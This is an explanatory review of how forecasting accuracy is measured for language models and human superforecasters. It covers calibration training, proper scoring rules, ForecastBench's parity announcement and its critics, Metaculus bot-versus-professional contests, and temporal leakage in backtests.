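Developers can also train models to state better probabilities. Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems. Each model estimated its chance of being right before reasoning and again after answering. The training compared the first estimate with the share of several attempts that succeeded, and the second with whether that answer was right. They then tested the second estimate, without further training, on GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test factual knowledge. The table gives the ECE for this method and for training that rewarded only correct answers.

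| Test | 7B, answers only | 7B, with confidence training | 30B, answers only | 30B, with confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Confidence training helped in every case. For the larger model, it carried over almost perfectly to GPQA but not well to SimpleQA, where the model answered about 5% of the questions correctly. If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA, its ECE of 0.399 implies an average confidence of about 45%. The maths figures are slightly optimistic because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths test to choose which version of each model to report.

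The larger model discriminated between its right and wrong answers better on TriviaQA than on maths, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.797. However, its estimates of how often it was right were less accurate on TriviaQA, where its ECE was five times as large.

A less compute-intensive approach leaves the language model unchanged and adds a separate predictor of whether its answers are correct. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) tested small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, as well as separate models that assess its answers. These could improve calibration on tasks similar to their training tasks, but not consistently on programming and factual questions.

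Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, studied nine open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest systems. The models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.268, and the probabilities they assigned to their own words had an average ECE of 0.197. Zollo and colleagues recalibrated these word probabilities by isotonic regression, using agreement between two sampled responses to each question as a substitute for correct answers. This reduced the average ECE to 0.069 on new questions from the same dataset, but they also found a case where recalibration was worse than doing nothing.

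When the correction was fitted on one set of maths problems and applied to another, it raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. Across different sets of factual and science questions, it still reduced the ECE, from 0.290 to 0.180. A second version, which also learned from the model's internal state, reduced the ECE in both tests, to 0.095 on the maths problems and 0.157 on the questions.

Zollo and colleagues also tried a method that needs no earlier data. It samples 100 responses to each new question and uses the share that agree with the answer as the confidence. Its ECE was 0.035 on maths and 0.141 on the other questions. The method cannot apply a correction fitted to the wrong dataset, because it involves no fitting. However, it requires 100 extra responses for every question and still gives high confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time.

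## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues could rank 15 language models by Brier score because every model answered the same 200 questions. Forecasters of real events often answer different ones. Someone who made forecasts in 2024 and someone who made them in 2026 faced different elections, prices and wars, and one set of events may have been easier to predict than the other. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much easier, as well as a score that gives forecasters no reason to misstate what they believe.

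### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer is worse. Let $q$ be the probability a forecaster believes and $p$ the one the forecaster states. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

This is lowest only when $p=q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the outcome that happened, is also strictly proper.

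The average distance between forecast and outcome isn't a proper score, though it looks just as reasonable. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, the expected distance is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$. This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. Someone who believes 70% expects to be off by 0.42 if they report 70%, but by only 0.30 if they report 100%.

Even a harmless-looking change of scale can break the property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

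$$\text{Brier Index}=\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100$$

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. The index was first described as strictly proper because it keeps the order of Brier scores, but two readers pointed out that this was a mistake. For a single question, the index is 100 times one minus the distance between forecast and outcome, so forecasters can raise their expected score by overstating their certainty. The problem shrinks quickly with more questions. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one.

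### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score mixes several things that a comparison should keep apart. Sort $n$ forecasts by their stated probability, so that $n_k$ of them have the value $p_k$. Let $\bar{y}_k$ be how often the event happened in that group and $\bar{y}$ how often it happened overall. Then

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

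Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event was, which the forecaster cannot control.

The prognostic model that correctly gives patients a risk of 10% or 60% shows how much uncertainty and resolution can change between populations. In the general practice, where half the patients are high-risk, uncertainty is 0.2275 and resolution is 0.0625, which gives a Brier score of 0.165. In the hospital, where 90% are high-risk, uncertainty is 0.2475 and resolution is 0.0225, which gives a score of 0.225, over a third worse even though every probability is still correct.

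A score can also improve while the forecasts get worse. For example, a forecaster might always answer 30%, first in a period when the event happens 30% of the time and then in one when it happens 10% of the time.

| | Event happens 30% of the time | Event happens 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 |

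The forecaster is perfectly calibrated in the first period and 20 points too high in the second. The raw score still improves, because uncertainty falls by 0.12 and the miscalibration adds only 0.04.

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but fit badly when a tournament mixes topics. For example, half the questions might ask whether a minister will resign this month, which happens 5% of the time, and half whether a sporting record will stand, which happens 95% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these two rates would get a resolution of 0.2025 out of a possible 0.25, despite being unable to tell which ministers are more likely to resign.

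### Skill scores

The usual remedy is to compare the forecaster with a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

$$\text{skill score}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0. If the reference always gives the event's actual frequency in each period, its Brier score is the uncertainty term. The forecaster who always answers 30% then scores $1-0.21/0.21=0$ in the first period and $1-0.13/0.09\approx-0.44$ in the second. The negative score correctly shows that the forecasts have become worse than the reference.

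However, nobody knew the new frequency in advance. If the reference is the old frequency, which people did know, the skill score is zero in both periods. A negative skill score against the new frequency therefore shows that the forecasts no longer fit, but it doesn't show that anybody else could have done better at the time.

Skill scores from different periods aren't fully comparable either. The prognostic model's skill score against the local frequency is 0.27 in the general practice and 0.09 in the hospital, because the hospital's patients differ less from one another, which limits the score any model can achieve there.

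### Linking forecasters through a shared reference

Another approach estimates how hard each question was. Write forecaster $i$'s squared error on question $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=a_i+d_j+e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the forecaster's general level of error, $d_j$ is the question's difficulty and $e_{ij}$ is chance. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. It can compare people who never answered the same question, provided that other forecasters link them. In this invented example, A forecasts in spring, B in autumn, and a reference forecaster R in both.

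| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | – |
| R | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| B | – | 0.15 |

A's raw score is clearly better than B's. But R scored 0.06 worse in autumn, which suggests that the autumn questions were harder. A beat R by 0.04 and B beat R by 0.05, so after adjusting for difficulty, B is better by 0.01.

The adjustment assumes that A would also have beaten R by 0.04 on the autumn questions. If A's errors were instead always 71% of R's, as in spring, A would have scored 0.143 in autumn and beaten B. The three forecasters' actual scores don't show which assumption is right, because A made no forecasts in autumn.

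R must also be equally good in both periods, and R's scores must vary with question difficulty. A reference that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so its scores don't show which questions were hard. If no single forecaster answered questions in both periods, the comparison needs a chain of forecasters whose periods overlap, and each link adds error.

### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

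ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known attempt to compare AI systems with people in this way. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over the following months. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score gives both halves equal weight. Because nobody knows the answers when the questions are asked, the benchmark avoids the leakage that can spoil tests on past events.

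The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, who made forecasts for the benchmark in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues note that the two can therefore be compared only through models that came in between. In October 2025 the adjusted Brier scores were 0.081 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model at the time.

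For dataset questions the institute estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it uses the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the published code and data to find out what this does to the scores. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average of a forecaster's squared error minus the market's, and $C$ the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. The published figure is

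$$\left(1-\sqrt{C+\bar{a}}\right)\times 100$$

Because $C$ depends on which questions have resolved so far, a forecaster's published index can change even when nobody has made a new forecast. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' $\bar{a}$ is −0.0173. Their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, as $C$ rose from about 0.056 to 0.077.

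Ratios also change with $C$. In April the nearest AI system had an index of 75.8 on market questions, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put that system's error at about 50% above the superforecasters'. With August's value of $C$, the same forecasts would give about 33%. The difference between two values of $\bar{a}$ does not depend on $C$, so it is safer to quote than the ratio.

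Dominus also tested whether the adjustment is neutral, using more than 400,000 forecasts on market questions. If it were, then when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher on a question, everyone else's should be 0.10 higher too. It was actually about 0.067 higher. Forecasters' caution could be one reason. If the market price is 90% and a forecaster answers 80%, the forecaster's squared error is 0.03 higher than the market's when the event happens and 0.17 lower when it doesn't. A set of questions with many surprises will therefore make cautious forecasters look more accurate than they are.

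A second check sorted questions by how close the market price was to 50%, a measure that doesn't depend on the outcome. The average entry did best relative to the market on questions priced nearest 50%. The gap between the groups nearest to and farthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. For the 90 strongest entries, the gap was only 0.013. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool changed their $\bar{a}$ from −0.0173 to −0.0179. So the assumption is false in general but seems to affect this comparison little. The check covers only market questions, and the dataset half still depends on the chain of models.

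### The announcement of parity

Bastani and colleagues extrapolated a linear trend and forecast that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026, the same method gave March 2027, or May 2027 using the Brier Index instead of the Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that the two-month difference comes only from the choice of scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

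The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI entry was Cassi AI's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

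The claim of "parity" is based on a significance test. The null hypothesis was that a system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two were equally accurate, the system would fall at least this far behind by chance 14% of the time, which is too often to reject equality at the usual 5% threshold.

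But a test can also fail to reject equality because it has too little data. Suppose a system trails the superforecasters by two standard errors over 400 questions. Its one-sided p-value is 0.02, and people would call it worse. With the same average gap over only 100 questions, the standard error doubles, the p-value is 0.16, and the system becomes "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters without having improved.

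To show that two forecasters perform equally well, researchers would choose in advance a margin below which a difference wouldn't matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. ForecastBench's results on market questions are far from meeting this test. Dominus puts $\bar{a}$ at −0.0220 for Cassi AI's system (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and −0.0173 for the superforecasters (−0.0354 to −0.0016). If the two errors are independent, the system's lead of 0.0047 has an interval from roughly −0.020 to 0.029. Either could therefore be ahead of the other by more than 0.0173, the superforecasters' estimated lead over the market.

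The Forecasting Research Institute was fairly careful in its claims. It wrote "likely", listed the overlapping intervals among its caveats, and described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. Its announcement is a reasonable best guess because the top systems' estimates are now close to the superforecasters', but the p-values support it less than they seem to.

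### Objections to the comparison

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by individuals who worked mostly alone and had little chance to update them. Good Judgment's own forecasters normally work in teams and revise their estimates, and the company cites trials in which teams beat individuals. The institute had already conceded that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round had appeared by early December.

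The age of the human forecasts matters less for some claims than for others. The difficulty adjustment is meant to estimate whether a system is as accurate as those 39 people were in July 2024. But no adjustment of the old forecasts can show whether the system would beat a team of superforecasters working today, with time to talk and AI tools of their own.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results thought the comparison was unfair to the models because it set a single model against a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts. This objection applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines multiple models.

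Another objection is that a program can look up thousands of price series and base rates that no person has time for. The institute agrees that this probably helps on dataset questions, so it emphasized the result on market questions. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Someone who just wants accurate forecasts of such things has no reason to discount the program's advantage. Good Judgment's stronger argument is that its clients ask about new situations with little data, so ForecastBench's questions are a poor sample of theirs.

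When many systems are entered, one may also rank above the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in the institute's own survey who makes this point. If ten systems are each truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one ranks above them is 82%. Something like this may have happened on the preliminary board, where four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 and only one still did in mid-April.

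The institute reduces such flukes by making new entries wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard. Luck by a single entry also can't explain why systems from several developers came close at once, but bad luck among the superforecasters could. Every system is compared with the same human score, and half of that score comes from 57 market questions. If the superforecasters were unlucky on those questions, all the systems would look better by comparison.

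### Copying the market

The best-supported objection is that systems copy market prices. On the main leaderboard, forecasters receive each market question's price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues themselves reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They added that a system could do better by looking up the current price.

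The institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much the price improves their forecasts. In Dominus's analysis, the models had a typical index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

However, copying can't explain a score above the market's. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median were both significantly more accurate than the market when tested on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is only partly convincing for Cassi AI's system,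 which drew attention because it ranked so high.

Dominus describes these as tests against the price that forecasters were shown, but the score subtracts the price on the day of the deadline, which was later and more accurate (0.077 against 0.084). Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown, and the tests understate the two leaders' advantage over that price.

The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Both sides therefore started from the market and improved on it by a similar amount. This is evidence about their accuracy when a good price is available, but it gives little idea of how either would do on a question that no market covers.

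Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% before the cut was made. But the period includes little more than a dozen decisions, and one correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of better judgment, since an overconfident forecaster would have made it too.

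### Professionals against bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the need for difficulty adjustment by giving the forecasters it compares the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in the first four months of 2026 between ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen by Metaculus for their record on the site, and a team of ten bots. From a field of 173 bots, Metaculus picked the ten that did best on other questions in the same tournament, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions it shared with the Pros. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench.

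Each team's forecast was the median of its members' for yes-or-no questions, with similar averages for multiple-choice and numerical ones. If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{Pros}}$ are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened, the bots' score on a question is

$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

This is a difference between two logarithmic scores. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 66%, the bots get −9.5.

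The bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season. The table's interval for summer 2026 is calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that season.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
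|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The spring result is better evidence that the teams are nearly equal because its interval is narrower, even though the summer result is closer to zero and has the higher p-value. Someone who had decided beforehand that a five-point difference doesn't matter could conclude from the spring result, but not the summer one, that the teams were equal for practical purposes. Metaculus warns that the spring result is not a tie.

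Within each season, this is stronger evidence than ForecastBench's because the bots and the Pros are compared directly rather than through a chain of models. The improvement from one season to the next, however, is measured by comparing bots that answered different questions, with the Pros as the shared reference. This assumes that the Pros were equally good each season and that the questions left as much room for a gap between them and the bots. When most outcomes are nearly certain, everyone's forecasts are similar and every score is close to zero. A fall from 20 points to about one is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but differences in the questions could explain some of it.

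Individual people still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots to a team helped only up to a point. In summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Rankings in open tournaments are harder to interpret because entrants choose which questions to answer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551 in the site's Summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 37th among them. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) still compares such placings to exhibition matches, despite working with a company that makes one of the bots.

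The Metaculus contests also cover a limited range of questions, all of which resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI systems at least as good as the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far that carries over to other kinds. One other kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

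## Testing forecasters on events that have already happened

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests use questions about future events, so their organisers wait weeks or months for each score. That is too slow for a developer comparing twenty versions of a forecasting system, so developers usually backtest instead. They choose a past date, give the system only information that was available by then, ask it about later events whose outcomes are known, and score the answers at once. Backtests can also be large. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,417 resolved questions and 15 million stored documents, and reports that it can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

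A backtest is meant to score forecasts that depend only on $I_{t_0}$, everything published before the forecast date $t_0$. Temporal leakage is any later information that reaches the forecaster. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the inputs contain later information, from parametric leakage, where the model's training data contained the outcomes.

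### Rolling the forecast date forward

For a single series of numbers, such as a shop's daily sales, the standard backtest is rolling-origin evaluation. The evaluator fits a model to the data up to a date $t_1$ (the origin), forecasts the value $h$ steps later, and compares the forecast with what happened. The origin then moves forward to $t_2$, and so on. With $K$ origins, the estimated error is

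$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(\hat{y}_{t_k+h\mid t_k},\;y_{t_k+h}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_{t_k+h\mid t_k}$ uses only data up to $t_k$. Refitting the model at every origin is optional. Keeping one fitted model and rolling only the forecast window is cheaper, but it tests a model that nobody updates.

Shuffling the days before splitting them into training and test data makes forecasts look too accurate, because the model can use data from after the day it is predicting, which isn't available in a real forecast. Suppose a series moves each day by an unpredictable amount with variance $\sigma^2$. The best forecast of any future value is today's value, with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$ for tomorrow and $30\sigma^2$ for 30 days ahead. After shuffling, most test days have a training day on either side, and the midpoint of those two values has an expected squared error of only $\sigma^2/2$.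 The shuffled test therefore understates the squared error of a 30-day forecast by a factor of about 60.

When people trained a separate model on each series, keeping the series in order was enough to separate training data from test data. Developers now train time-series foundation models on huge collections of series, and users apply them to new series without further training. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models and found 401 datasets. Only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. A dataset on Australian electricity demand was training data for some models and a test of performance on unseen data for others. Such overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets as they pass them on.

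Removing every overlapping dataset still leaves a subtler leak, because different series often respond to the same events. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid that withheld all of the metro's passenger numbers from the model. When the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the metro's test period, the average error was 439. When those series continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower.

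Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a case where few were. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and asked it to forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they ran through the Covid crash to December 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 for the version that stopped early and 190 for the other. After that the errors were almost identical (108.7 and 108.3), which suggests that the advantage came from the crash data and not simply from having more data. Meyer and colleagues call the result unambiguous, but the longer data helped in only eight of ten training runs, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in full-sized foundation models. They propose using only test observations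 from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

### How later information reaches a language model

Language models have the same problem with text, and many can also search the web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of several kinds of leak.

A model's training data can include material from after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model's default response was that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly placed a meeting in San Francisco on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. They don't claim this as proof, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the answer could have been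 a guess. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, but a developer can still add newer facts to the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Zhang and Stadie's *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that instructing a model to ignore later information fails because models can't reliably date what they have learned.

Search is a bigger source of leakage. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even if every page in the results is old, their ranking can reflect what people found important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

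El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-restricted searches reveal later information. They ran such searches on Google for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model grade about 39,000 pages for information from after the cutoff date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong hint, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had been edited, and others were old articles beside a list of new headlines. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

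On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, the same language model had a Brier score of 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with the clean pages and 0.108 with the strongly leaking pages. The effect of leakage is probably larger here than in an ordinary backtest, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions with a known leak and supplied the leaking pages (about five per question) separately from the 70 or so clean pages that would normally surround them.

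Revised figures have long been a problem when testing predictions in finance. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases now hold only the restated numbers, so a trading rule tested on data for 2000 can react to a fraud that investors hadn't yet discovered. Official statistics pose the same problem because agencies publish a first estimate and later revise it. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) include a question on British economic growth that avoids ambiguity about which figures to compare by asking whether the first estimate for one quarter will exceed the first estimate for the previous quarter.

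The choice of questions can leak the answer even when none of the documents do. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no", because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, such as one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036.

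Suppose that 100 events might happen by 2036 and 40 eventually do, five of them in the first year. A backtest at the end of that year contains only those five, all with the answer "yes". A forecaster who sensibly gives every event a 40% chance gets a Brier score of 0.36 on them, while one who always answers 100% gets a perfect score of 0. Over all 100 events, their scores would be 0.24 and 0.60. To avoid this distortion, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the time of the test.

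Writing questions from old news articles causes a similar bias, because news mostly reports things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same dataset, without giving it any documents. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would give 50%. It got only 55% right on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, a similar site.

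The choice of questions can leak outcomes even when models cannot search later material. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let models search a fixed archive of posts from the discussion site Reddit, with a strict date limit. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. But they had kept only questions on which the archive strongly supported the side that turned out to be right. As Wang and colleagues point out, this favours questions that the archive already answers. Searching would therefore probably help less on an ordinary mix of questions, where posts often point to the wrong answer.

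### Measuring the leak

The common check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecast. The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than a year later, and the check can't distinguish this effect from leakage.

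Let $m$ be the model's measured Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, and $m_0$ the score it would have had using legitimate knowledge alone. The inflation is

$$B=m_0-m$$

and the backtest shows only $m$. If $m$ is 0.10, then $m_0$ could be anything from 0.10 to 1, so $B$ could be anything from 0 to 0.90. Adding more questions doesn't narrow this range. Zhang and Stadie conclude that measuring $B$ takes some reference from outside the backtest, and they offer two.

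If the model's training cutoff is known, the evaluator can check whether error jumps suddenly for questions that resolved after it. A jump suggests that the model remembered earlier outcomes, because memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. This test measures leakage only for questions that resolved close to the cutoff.

The other reference is a clean model, one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Comparing the two models separates leakage from the effect of recency, much as a similar comparison separates contamination from a change in difficulty on ordinary benchmarks. If the clean model's Brier score is 0.03 worse on questions after the tested model's cutoff than on those before it, and the tested model's is 0.08 worse, the extra 0.05 counts as leakage. A measured score of 0.12 on the earlier questions is then adjusted to 0.17. The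 method assumes that both models' legitimate knowledge fades equally fast. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old and weak GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055, because a weak model has little recent knowledge to lose.

They also derive how much a partial memory is worth. Let $w$ be the fraction of the distance from the honest forecast to the true outcome that the leak moves the model. The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest one, so the Brier score falls by

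$$b_0\,\big(1-(1-w)^2\big)=b_0\,w(2-w)$$

where $b_0$ is the honest squared error. If a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, $b_0$ is 0.36. A leak that moves it halfway, to 70%, cuts the error to 0.09, which is already three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong.

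Zhang and Stadie tested the method by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of one open model on the same 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The difference between the copies was about zero for questions with no documents and rose steadily to 0.063 for questions with 64 documents each. At that highest level, it was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted roughly the right pattern but overestimated the inflation for the hardest questions.

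The jump at the cutoff was a less accurate measure of the inflation, at 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy that saw them learned to favour "no", which made its forecasts on later questions worse and widened the gap. Adding 0.052 to the score would have overcorrected it by 0.028, more than the inflation itself. Zhang and Stadie sensibly advise against using a jump to correct the overall score.

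The method found little leakage in current models. Five models showed apparent leakage, but none showed a significant amount after comparison with a clean model. However, these tests could reliably detect only inflation of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.02, so leakage large enough to change that ranking could easily go unnoticed. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose error jumped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time. A comparison with models from other companies put the jump at 0.034, which was not significant. The GPT-5.5 finding also rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, so it is more a reason to check further than a measurement of how much the model's scores are inflated.

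### When the backtest is clean and still misleads

Paleka and colleagues also argue that a backtest without any leakage may predict future performance badly, because many outcomes in one period depend on the same few events. In September 2024, a forecaster facing dozens of questions about American policy in 2025 could assume that one candidate would win the presidential election and answer them all accordingly. If the guess was right, the forecaster would beat everyone who had allowed for both results.

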